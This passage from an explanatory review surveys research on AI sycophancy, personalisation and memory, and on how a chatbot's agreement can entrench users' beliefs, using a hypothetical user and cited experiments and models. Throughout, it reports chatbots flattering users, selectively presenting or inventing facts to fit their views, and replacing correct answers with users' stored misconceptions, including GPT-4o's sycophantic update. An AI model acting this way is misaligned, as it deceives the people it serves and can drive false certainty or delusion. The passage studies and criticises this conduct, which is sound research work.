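WildChat's users may also be unusual. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with six months of conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found WildChat heavily skewed towards expert users and automated requests. On Copilot, individuals barely changed their habits, and the trends in the whole population came mostly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. Diversity across a site could therefore fall even if no individual user's thinking narrowed. Following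 individual users, as Qiu and colleagues did, helps rule this out, but their evidence was weakest in that analysis.

The loop also depends on models absorbing their users' opinions, which may not happen much. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that preference training on two popular public datasets hardly changed the stances models expressed. The models had already acquired those stances in an earlier stage of training, in which they imitated example answers.

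### When different audiences train different models

Feedback that is more one-sided can shift a model's stances. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical models on simulated ratings derived from US opinion surveys. In each pair, 90% of the simulated raters were Democrats for one model and 90% were Republicans for the other. The researchers then asked both models 160 new questions on which the parties differ sharply.

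The paired models chose different answers on 12% to 41% of these questions, depending on the model family. In all 15 runs, the average difference went in the expected political direction. With gentler training, which was tested on two families, the paired models disagreed on only 3% to 4% of questions. Even models trained on the same ratings would probably disagree on some questions by chance, and the experiment had no such pairs for comparison.

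Törnberg and colleagues fear a spiral in which people choose a model that suits their politics, the model learns from them, and the next users have a stronger reason to choose by politics too. An experiment with 1,884 Americans provides some evidence that people choose this way. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when people were paid for accurate answers. But nobody has tested whether users would notice and act on the differences that the partisan training produced.

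Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four models. Small initial differences grew when users cared enough about political fit and models learned quickly enough from their audiences. This happened under some realistic settings but not others.

In a test with one small model, mixing the audiences' feedback prevented most of the divergence. Disagreement between two copies fell from 31.9% when each learned only from its own side to 3.8% when both learned from the general population. But Qiu and colleagues' theorem also describes a single model that learns from everyone, and there more users make lock-in easier. Shared feedback could therefore entrench one belief in all groups, instead of a different belief in each.

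### Whether refitting cures entrenchment or feeds it

Refitting looks much safer in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a mathematical model of people whose surroundings keep changing. Let $V$ be a user's values, $M$ the assistant's estimate of them, and $E$ the values that would suit current conditions. They change according to

$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M).$$

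The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull on the user, $w$ is how readily the user learns from the world, and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. If conditions change at a steady speed, the user ends up trailing behind them by a time of

$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $w = 0.05$, a person without an assistant lags by 20 steps. With an assistant, and with $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both at the paper's default of 0.1, the lag is 40 steps. The lag rises to 220 steps if the assistant updates ten times more slowly and falls to 22 if it updates ten times faster. Faster refitting therefore reduces the delay the assistant adds but never quite removes it.

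Never refitting is much worse. If conditions change once and then stay fixed, an assistant that updates at all, however slowly, eventually lets the user catch up. If $\lambda$ is zero and the other numbers stay the same, the assistant keeps pulling the user towards the original values, and the user gets only a third of the way to the new ones.

The user may not notice the delay. In this model, people keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if both are out of date. The paper calls this a trust trap. The delay can also spread to institutions if they follow public opinion. When users change their views more slowly, institutions change more slowly too, which gives users less to catch up with.

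The paper suggests weakening the assistant's influence whenever the user falls behind $E$. But someone would have to decide what $E$ is, and the paper concedes that resisting prevailing norms is sometimes a moral necessity. A user whose society is becoming crueller would be better off lagging behind its norms.

The two models predict different effects from refitting because they make different assumptions about users. In the model of changing norms, the world influences people just as much however often the assistant agrees with them. In Qiu and colleagues' model, users count each agreement as new evidence, so evidence from the world makes up a shrinking share of the total. Refitting should help Charlie if he treats the chatbot as repeating his own view, but could harm him if he treats it as a second opinion.

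A developer could test whether refitting an assistant to users' preferences reduces or increases entrenchment by randomly assigning new users to one of three assistants: one that stays frozen, one that learns from the user's own group, and one that learns from people outside that group. Suppose that after some months a well-known study turns out to be wrong. If refitting reduces entrenchment, users of the assistant that learns from their group should revise their beliefs sooner than users of the frozen one. If it increases entrenchment, they should revise them later, and they should have grown more confident beforehand without any new evidence. The assistant that learns from outsiders would help show whether the feedback loop between users and their assistant was responsible. In Törnberg and colleagues' simulation, sending users' feedback to randomly chosen models largely stopped those models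 from drifting apart.

Repeating some questions within a single session would help separate real changes of mind from noise. The experiment would also need people who use no assistant, since both kinds of assistant could slow people down. Such people may be hard to find. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether any human behaviour untouched by AI is left to sample.

Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run experiments of this kind. They suggest outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen users. That would show how the replies affect people, but only the developer can vary which ratings go back into training.

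## How closely deployed assistants fit the argument

Charlie's developer fitted a score to him alone, trained the chatbot on long conversations and kept the score fixed. Mainstream developers have mostly used pooled ratings of single answers, along with written principles, so their assistants don't match the argument exactly. But assistants now keep notes on each user, which brings them closer to it, because an old opinion in those notes can affect answers months later.

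### One score for everybody

Carroll and colleagues think two objectives describe standard RLHF better than optimising a user's initial preferences does, and which one applies depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a small piece of text, the score reflects the raters' state of mind at the end, because they judge the answer only after reading all of it. Training can then reward answers that win the rater over along the way, for instance by flattery or by hiding information. If a step is a whole reply, training counts only the next reply and ignores the rest of the conversation.

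Real ratings also come from many people in many states of mind, so the score may not match what any one person has ever wanted. Carroll and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain assumptions, pooling ratings works like a Borda count, an election in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Charlie's ratings would be a small share of the pool, and they might not be included at all.

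A pooled score therefore contains nothing about Charlie's friend. But it can still be generally higher for answers that match whatever view the user has expressed, and Charlie expresses his in his question.

Some of the ratings now come from users themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, with changes to memory and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Shapira and colleagues suspect that letting people rate answers to their own prompts encourages sycophancy, as does the AI newsletter Interconnects. But all users got the same update, so Charlie's thumbs-up had no more effect on his own conversations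 than on anyone else's.

### Fitting a score to one person

Training a separate reward model for each user would normally take thousands of ratings per person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, reduce this to between 10 and 20 by assuming that people care about the same few qualities but give them different weights. User $i$'s score for an answer is

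$$r_i(x,y) = \lambda_i^1\,\phi^1(x,y) + \lambda_i^2\,\phi^2(x,y) + \dots + \lambda_i^J\,\phi^J(x,y).$$

Each $\phi$ measures one quality of the answer and is the same for everybody. The $\lambda$s are the user's weights.

Suppose there are two qualities, reassurance and brevity. Answer A, which agrees with Charlie about his friend, scores 1 for reassurance and 0.5 for brevity. Answer B, which questions his reading, scores 0 for reassurance and 1 for brevity. If Charlie's weights are 1.25 and 0.5, A totals 1.5 and B totals 0.5, so the predicted chance that he picks A is 73%, as before. For someone with weights of −0.5 and 1, A would total 0 and B would total 1, so the predicted chance of picking A would be 27%.

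The method learns the shared qualities from a dataset in which many people have rated the same pairs of answers. For a new user, it keeps these qualities fixed and estimates only that user's weights. It chooses each question to be as informative as possible. If Charlie's first few choices show that he likes reassurance but leave it unclear whether he likes brevity, the next pair will differ mainly in length. In one test, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

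Shenfeld and colleagues tried the method on 28 volunteers, using 15 choices to learn how much weight each person gave to different qualities in an answer and 15 more to test the result. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The qualities came from simulated users who differed in preferences such as whether they liked long answers, so the test measured tastes in style more than beliefs.

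This is close to Charlie's per-user reward model, and the weights stay the same until someone asks the user new questions. But the method adjusts one answer at a time without retraining the language model, so it creates no incentive to steer a user over a long conversation.

It is also unclear how well such methods work on real people. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They fitted the model to 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, who had typically made about 225 comparisons each. It predicted about 67% of unseen choices, compared with 64% for the standard reward model they started from. But removing the personal parts changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For people the model hadn't been fitted to, adding a personal part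 learned from five comparisons made predictions slightly worse.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. Among simulated users who often disagreed, a user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared set. The method could still have missed preferences that are weaker or that the model represents differently. Eldagla and colleagues also report that a data-preparation bug affected the higher accuracy figures published for LoRe, an earlier per-user method.

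These results can be reconciled with the 67% win rate. The volunteers compared personalised answers with GPT-4o's defaults, so some of the gain could have come from tastes they all shared. In most of their other experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues simulated the raters with language models, because few existing datasets have many people rating the same answers. A reward model built from Charlie's ratings alone might mostly capture the preferences he shares with everyone else.

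### Keeping notes on the user

It is much easier to write down what Charlie thinks. Many assistants accept custom instructions, which the user writes once and the product adds to every conversation. Memory systems automatically extract short notes from a conversation, store them, and insert the ones that seem relevant to a later request into the text the model reads. Neither method changes the model's weights.

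ChatGPT's memory now relies less on the user's instructions. According to OpenAI, it at first saved a memory only when given a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Since April 2025 it has also drawn on past chats through a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming". The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a later version that writes a prose profile of the user without being asked. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reports that OpenAI began rolling out its new memory system to paying US users in June 2026, with free users to follow. According to the technology site Thurrott, users can review the profile and manage its contents.

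Other companies have more user data to draw on. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google's Gemini can use a person's search history and that Meta's AI app uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram.

### Whether notes make models more agreeable

Jain and colleagues had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, and each sent it 90 messages on average. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. In each case, forum members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a student's full chat history, and with a short profile based on that history.

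| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with chat history (percentage points) | Change with profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The profiles usually had a larger effect than the conversations they summarised. They didn't contain the students' opinions about the dilemmas, so the models weren't repeating a stored belief. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with each profile, mattered more than the profile's contents. Some models agreed more even when the added text was irrelevant. Unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks raised agreement by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini.

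In a separate test, students rated how closely models' explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Giving models the chat history made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale than when it couldn't infer them at all.

In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at the AI company Writer directly tested how stored beliefs affect a model's answers. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a model a related question and counted how often it replaced an answer it had previously got right with the user's mistaken one. On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it had the whole earlier conversation, and 18% to 41%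 of the time when it had notes from one of three commercial memory systems. On the science and medicine questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

The notes often preserved the user's claim but left out the assistant's correction. With one memory system, Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). The user's reply mattered much more. If the user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%.

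Bensal and colleagues also varied the notes and the surrounding instructions separately. Using notes in place of the chat history raised the rate of sycophancy about 2.4 times on the science questions and 1.6 times on the moral ones. Using the memory system's instructions raised it 1.8 and 1.3 times, respectively. Jain and colleagues' suspicion about instructions therefore seems partly right, but the notes also increase sycophancy.

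When the memory held a user's correct belief, models that had first answered wrongly switched to the right answer on 72% to 87% of the moral questions and 38% to 43% of the science ones. Stored beliefs thus moved answers towards the user's view whether or not it was true, which is how an assistant would have to behave to entrench beliefs. But both experiments measured only replies, not whether anyone's belief became firmer. Jain and colleagues also couldn't test the memory built into commercial chatbots, because companies don't offer it through the interfaces that researchers use.

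### An opinion saved in January

Suppose Charlie tells his assistant in January that his friend is pulling away, and the assistant saves this as a note. In March the friend explains that work has been overwhelming. Charlie believes him but doesn't tell the assistant. In June the friend doesn't reply for three days, and Charlie asks the assistant what to make of it, without giving an opinion.

Suppose half of the starting model's replies treat the silence as rejection and half suggest that the friend is busy. Without the note, there is no view to match, so a pooled reward model might score both kinds equally and the split would stay even. With the note, suppose the reward model gives an extra point to replies that match the saved view. At an optimisation strength of 2, training multiplies the odds of such replies by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and 88% of replies then treat the silence as rejection.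 In June, Charlie would have guessed that his friend was busy, so a chatbot that flattered his current view would have served him better than one relying on the old note.

The note acts like the fixed $\theta_0$ in the initial-reward objective, because every later answer depends on what Charlie thought in January. But nobody has trained this assistant to preserve that view, and it would score just as well if the note recorded the opposite one. So the assistant need not have an incentive for reward lock-in, and any entrenchment would be a side effect. That entrenchment would also be easier to undo, since deleting the note removes its influence on the next answer.

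*PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for models with long-term memory, reports that models usually reinforce a belief stored in memory when the new question is ambiguous or open-ended. This suggests that questions like June's are risky.

A memory system that updates itself should help, but how much depends on how fast it updates and what it can observe. Suppose Charlie was 80% sure of a belief in January and 40% sure in March, and the assistant's estimate catches up gradually, as in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. If the assistant closed a tenth of the gap each month, it would still treat him as 69% sure in June. If it closed half, it would treat him as 45% sure. Both calculations assume that the assistant can detect his change of mind. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's newer memory can stop recommending places in a city once the user's trip there is over. But an opinion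 has no known end date for the assistant to use, and Charlie discussed his change of mind only with his sister.

Telling the assistant that a preference has changed doesn't always work either. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included cases in which users had changed a preference during earlier conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference 16% of the time when it had the full dialogue, and 22% to 49% of the time with seven different memory systems. The smaller Qwen3-8B did so at least half the time, with or without a memory system. Even when one memory system retrieved both the old and the new preference, as it did in nearly 99% of cases, Qwen3-8B answered correctly only 24% of the time. By contrast, a user's retraction worked well in Bensal and colleagues' test. The user took back the mistake in the same conversation, before the system had made its notes,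 so the mistake wasn't already stored.

### What people gain from personalisation

An assistant without personalisation still has its raters' preferences built into it. Suppose 70% of raters like explanations that give the answer first and 30% like explanations that work towards it. If a model started out giving both kinds equally often and was trained on the pooled score with the weak penalty from the first section ($\beta = 0.1$), it would work towards the answer in only about one in 4,800 replies. Nearly a third of people would almost never get the kind of explanation they wanted, and a more accurate estimate of the average preference would not help them.

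Sometimes this is a matter of access as well as taste. If a blind user saves a note that she uses a screen reader, the assistant can describe charts in words without a reminder each time. Someone with a poor memory may be unable to give that reminder. Notes like these can also go out of date, but the user will usually notice, whereas Charlie may not realise that an opinion from January has shaped the advice he gets in June.

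People also differ in what they value, and an assistant can respect that without agreeing with everything they believe. The devout woman who writes prayers with her assistant shouldn't have to defend her faith before each one. Jain and colleagues argue that an assistant can adapt to how people see themselves and still give constructive criticism, or recognise their politics and still introduce other perspectives. They warn that trying to eliminate sycophancy could damage forms of personalisation and empathy that users value.

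Xiang and colleagues found a drawback of this kind when they told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate. When the model had the full dialogue, its accuracy rose by 31.6 points on questions where a stored preference conflicted with the evidence. But on requests where it should have used the person's preferences, its accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points across the set-ups they tested.

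Alice's rule against unhealthy food works only if the assistant remembers it between conversations. Without that memory, the assistant would order her a burger the next day if she asked.

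## Why agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner

A chatbot's agreement can make Charlie surer that his friend is pulling away, even if he is neither vain nor gullible. This happens if he treats each reply as fresh evidence when the chatbot generated it to fit what he had just said. Batista and Griffiths show this with an idealised user who follows Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability. The rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how many times likelier the new evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false.

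### Evidence made to fit the belief

Let $p(h \mid d_0)$ be the probability that the user gives to hypothesis $h$ after some initial evidence $d_0$. The conversation then goes like this:

1. The user states a hypothesis, $h^*$. They state each one as often as they believe it, so someone who is 60% sure of a view states it 60% of the time.
2. The assistant produces an example, $d_1$, of the kind that would turn up if $h^*$ were true. The example has probability $p(d_1 \mid h^*)$, whatever the world is like.
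3. The user assumes that the example came from the world and updates by Bayes' rule.

Averaging the updated belief over everything the user might say and every example the assistant might give, we get

$$\sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \;\sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0) \;=\; \sum_{d_1} p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0) \;=\; p(h \mid d_0).$$

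The fraction is the updated belief. Its denominator is how often the user expected to see $d_1$, and the sum to its right is how often the assistant actually produces $d_1$. These are equal, so they cancel, and the example doesn't change the average belief. The calculation doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true.

Suppose 100 people are in Charlie's position. Each thinks there is a 60% chance that a friend is pulling away and a 40% chance that the friend is just busy. Friends who are pulling away send curt messages three-quarters of the time, and busy friends do so a quarter of the time. The chatbot picks one of the friend's messages to discuss, choosing curt and warm ones in the proportions that fit what the user has said.

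| View the user states | Users | See a curt message | See a warm message |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is pulling away | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| The friend is busy | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 45 |

A curt message triples the odds that the friend is pulling away, raising a user's estimate from 60% to 82%, while a warm one divides the odds by three, lowering the estimate to 33%. With 55 people at 82% and 45 at 33%, the average is still 60%. If all the friends were in fact busy and the chatbot had picked their messages at random, only 25 people would have seen a curt one, and the average would have fallen to 45%.

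Each person also grows more certain. Among the first eight messages, someone who keeps saying that the friend is pulling away will typically see six curt ones and become 99% sure of it, while someone who keeps saying that the friend is busy will typically see two and become 98% sure that the friend is busy. About 60 people end up convinced of one answer and 40 of the other, and these numbers would be the same if every friend really were pulling away.

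The average stays the same only because people state each view with a probability equal to their confidence in it. Real people may instead state whichever view they find more likely. All 100 would then say the friend is pulling away, and after one message their average belief in this would rise to 70%. So the group can also become more confident in its starting opinion, whether or not that opinion is true.

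### The test with number triples

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with the version of Wason's task described earlier, in which a chatbot supplied the triples and the rule was "all even numbers". Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, and then only two triples from the chatbot. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot told to fit the guess might offer 8-10-12, while one told to contradict it might offer 2-8-14. Both triples obey the true rule, so 8-10-12 could mislead people without being false.

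| Triples the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary chatbot, no instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group used a chatbot that enthusiastically praised their thinking but had no instructions about which triples to give, and 11.8% of the group found the rule.

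People whose triples fitted their guess became more confident in it, while people whose triples contradicted their guess became much less confident. This was also true among those who never found the rule.

The results on discovery are weaker. Batista and Griffiths predicted in advance that fewer people would find the rule when the triples fitted their guess than when they contradicted it. The difference was 5.7 percentage points in the predicted direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). They also predicted that people would do worse with the ordinary chatbot than with the contradicting one, and that difference was barely significant on a one-sided test. The largest gap, between the ordinary chatbot and the random list, was highly significant, but that comparison was not among their predictions.

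They also report that the ordinary chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one told to fit people's guesses. For discovery, though, they counted any difference within about 12 percentage points as equivalent, a generous margin when both rates are below 10%. Uneven dropout also complicates the results, because about 16% of the people given random triples never provided a final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of those whose triples fitted their guess.

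Most people care little about a rule for number triples, and Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the effect could differ for political or social beliefs. People hold those beliefs more firmly, which might make the beliefs harder to shift in either direction. But developers train models heavily to avoid offending people on such subjects, which might make the models more agreeable.

### A hundred rounds with a flatterer

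Chandra and colleagues follow a conversation for much longer and vary how often the chatbot flatters. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe within weeks of starting to talk to a chatbot.

As in the earlier example from their model, the chatbot sees two facts each round, each with a 60% chance of favouring the true answer to a yes-or-no question. The user starts out 50% sure of each answer and voices one every round, again choosing each answer with a probability equal to their current belief in it. With a fixed probability, the flattery rate, the chatbot reports whatever best supports what the user just said, whether true or made up. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. The user reasons perfectly, except that they believe the chatbot always reports one of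 the two facts at random.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 flattery rates and counted those in which the user at some point became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Each reported fact multiplies the odds on the answer it favours by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), so getting from 50% to 99% takes 12 more facts for the false answer than against it.

With no flattery, a run of bad luck this long happens in fewer than 1% of conversations. The rate is significantly higher even when the chatbot flatters in only a tenth of its replies. When it flatters in half of them, the model's settings imply that about 31% of users become 99% sure of the false answer. When it always flatters, its replies contain no information about the world, and half of users become that sure of the false answer. The chatbot confirms the first opinion a user voices, which raises their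 belief in it to 60% and makes them more likely to voice it again. About three times in four, the user ends up convinced of that first opinion.

Some of this harm comes from the invented facts. To separate their effect from that of flattery, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled users too, but less often than the flattering chatbot at every rate above zero.

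If the chatbot can't lie but picks the more agreeable of its two facts in every round, the settings imply that about 15% of users end up 99% sure of the false answer. That is down from 50% when it can lie, but still many times the rate with an impartial chatbot.

There is some evidence that real conversations contain a loop of this kind. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people whose chatbot conversations had become delusional. People influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while its influence on them lasted longer. These were extreme cases, so they can't show how often the same thing happens to ordinary users' beliefs.

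### Users who know about the flattery

To address the objection that most people have met flatterers and know how to discount them, Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows how the chatbot picks its replies but not how often it flatters. This user starts out thinking that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and works out the rate and the answer to the question together.

Informed users were much less likely to become 99% sure of the false answer. They did best against the chatbots that flattered most, because they soon noticed that such a chatbot agreed with everything and learned to ignore it. But at flattery rates from 10% to 50%, they still became 99% sure of the false answer significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. A flattering chatbot that had to tell the truth misled informed users more than one that could lie, probably because selective truths are harder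 to detect than inventions.

A reasoner who starts at 50% and has a correct picture of the source has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of something false. The informed user's picture is correct apart from the unknown flattery rate, so the same limit applies to this chance when it is averaged over all the rates the user considers possible. Similarly, *When Several Bayesians Agree* (2022) gives conditions under which nobody can design an experiment that is certain to lower a Bayesian's probability for a hypothesis.

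The claim in the title that chatbots can delude "even ideal Bayesians" is strongest for users who are wrong about the chatbot. For informed users, the extra risk is small. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter with so many users, and cite OpenAI head Sam Altman's point that 0.1% of a billion people is still a million.

They compare the informed user to a judge who knows that the prosecutor chooses which evidence to gather. The judge can allow for this and still convict more often, because the prosecutor only needs to get more cases over the threshold for conviction. Flattery can likewise push more people to an extreme without shifting the average belief.

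A more optimistic model comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their chatbot has a noisy estimate of the right answer and shifts it towards the user's leaning by an amount $\beta$. A user who expects a shift of $\hat\beta$ simply subtracts it. Take two users who lean in opposite directions, with a gap of $\Delta\mu$ between their first answers, and let $w$ be the weight they give to the advice. On average, the advice changes the gap by

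$$w\,\big[\,2(\beta - \hat\beta) - \Delta\mu\,\big].$$

Flattery keeps two users' beliefs further apart than an honest chatbot would only if the users don't expect it. Suppose the gap between their beliefs is 2, each gives the chatbot's answer a weight of 0.5, and the chatbot shifts its answer by 1 toward each user's view. If both users expect that shift, the gap shrinks to 1, as it would with an honest chatbot. If they expect no flattery, the gap stays at 2, and a shift of 1.5 would widen it to 2.5.

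The two models differ in what a flattering reply contains. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot always passes on its estimate, so a user can recover it by subtracting the flattery. When Chandra and colleagues' chatbot makes up a fact, the reply contains nothing for the user to recover.

It is reasonable to expect some flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann tried 102 models besides the ones in their main experiment, including leading ones as of September 2026, and every one gave more points in favour of the user's leaning than against it. Their experiment also suggests that people discount flattery on average. But suspicion doesn't always protect people. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they kept spiralling.

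### Other sources

The account so far leaves out everything that might correct Charlie, including his sister and the friend himself. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier models of delusional spiralling, which assume that the user talks only to a chatbot, and aims to add the influence of other people.

We can use Chandra and colleagues' numbers to estimate roughly how much outside evidence a user would need to start recovering from a false belief. Suppose a user who doesn't suspect flattery is already nearly certain of the false answer, and the chatbot always flatters. Every reply then adds one fact in favour of the false answer. An outside fact favours the truth 60% of the time and the false answer 40% of the time, so on average it cancels a fifth of a reply. The user would need more than five outside facts per reply to start recovering. If the chatbot can't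 lie, only 64% of its replies to this user support the false answer, and two outside facts per reply are enough. A rule against lying therefore helps people more if they also get information elsewhere.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, study the same contest with a differential equation. Let $H$ be the log-odds that the user gives to the false view. If the user has no prior tilt towards either view, we can write their equation, leaving out random noise, as

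$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - 2r \sinh H - E.$$

The feedback strength $a$ is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user, multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. The $r$ term pulls the user back towards indecision. $E$ is the strength of genuine evidence against the false view, weighted by how much the user trusts that evidence.

With $r = 0.5$ and no outside evidence, the user drifts back to being undecided if the level of flattery, $a$, is below 1, and settles on one view or the other if it is above 1. At $a = 2$, a user who has settled on the false view is about 90% sure of it. Steady evidence can still change their mind, and the same feedback then holds them to the true view. But the evidence has to be stronger than 0.90, compared with 0.33 at $a = 1.5$, so a moderate increase in flattery nearly triples the strength of evidence needed. These numbers have no natural units, and Ghosh and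 colleagues don't fit the model to data from real users.

It is harder for users to escape this feedback when the evidence $E$ comes from a chatbot that cherry-picks true facts. $E$ then changes with the user's belief and adds to the feedback, so trusting the cited sources more makes the problem worse.

People may also stop listening to anyone else. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) notes that some users come to trust the chatbot over outside sources, or to see mainstream knowledge as irrelevant next to the understanding they have built with it. This would shrink $E$ in the equation even if as much outside evidence were available as before.

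Like most people, Charlie would probably check a reply that surprised him sooner than one that confirmed what he thought. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) analyse how this habit affects an AI company's incentives. The company in their analysis wants its model to look as reliable on the user's topic as it does in the advertising, and gains nothing directly from agreement. They prove that if users check every answer equally often, the company does best by exaggerating, which pushes answers away from what users expect. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the company does best by moving at least some answers towards what users already believe, because users check those less. So checking can encourage flattery, unless people check the answers they like as carefully as the ones they don't. This incentive would add to the training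 causes of agreement described earlier, but the paper is a theory of what would benefit a company, not evidence that any company has such a policy.

### Asking for criticism

Charlie could instead tell the chatbot to argue with him. The closest thing to a test of this is one group in Batista and Griffiths' experiment, who saw triples that contradicted their guesses, although they hadn't asked to. They became less confident in their guesses, which was an improvement because most of the guesses were wrong. But only about half as many of them found the rule as in the group that saw random triples.

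The example 2-8-14 suggests why. It rules out "increases by 2" but fits "increases by the same amount each time", so people could replace one wrong guess with another. An opponent who only disputes a person's latest claim still lets that person decide which evidence comes up.

Criticism on request has a more basic problem. A chatbot that criticises Charlie's belief because he told it to would have done so whether or not the belief was true, just as it would have agreed with him either way.

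Arguing both sides works better, at least in theory. Suppose a user of Chandra and colleagues' truthful flatterer alternates between voicing the true answer and the false one, whatever they privately believe. The chatbot's facts then favour the truth 84% of the time when the user voices the true answer and 36% of the time when they voice the false one. The average is 60%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, so the flattery cancels out and the user can learn from the facts. If the chatbot is free to lie, the user learns nothing, but the replies still cancel out and the user's belief doesn't drift.

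Ghosh and colleagues recommend a similar way to detect flattery. The user starts several separate conversations, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest, and checks whether the assistant's evidence changes to match. For Charlie, this would mean opening a new chat in which the assistant can't access its notes on what he really thinks, and writing, as convincingly as he can, that his friend is probably just busy.

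## What experiments show about users' beliefs and choices

Experiments on how chatbots affect users' beliefs seem to disagree, largely because they use different comparison groups. People who talk to an agreeable chatbot end up more confident that they are right than people who talk to a critical one. There is much less evidence that an agreeable chatbot hardens people's views when it is compared with a neutral one. Compared with using no chatbot, talking to an ordinary assistant has even moved people away from their initial leaning.

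### Agreeable chatbots against critical ones

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the best-known evidence of hardening in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions, and reported that the models did so "49% more often" than humans.

The 49% figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On general advice questions, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* puts individual models between 38 and 55 points above the human rate. A 49% relative increase would have brought the models' rate on the advice questions to only 58%. On Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the human rate was zero by definition and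 the models' rate was 51%. According to Stanford University (2026), the 49 is an average over these two kinds of prompt.

These rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. The median model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, so the rates omit most replies to those questions. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found the same pattern however it classified the omitted replies.

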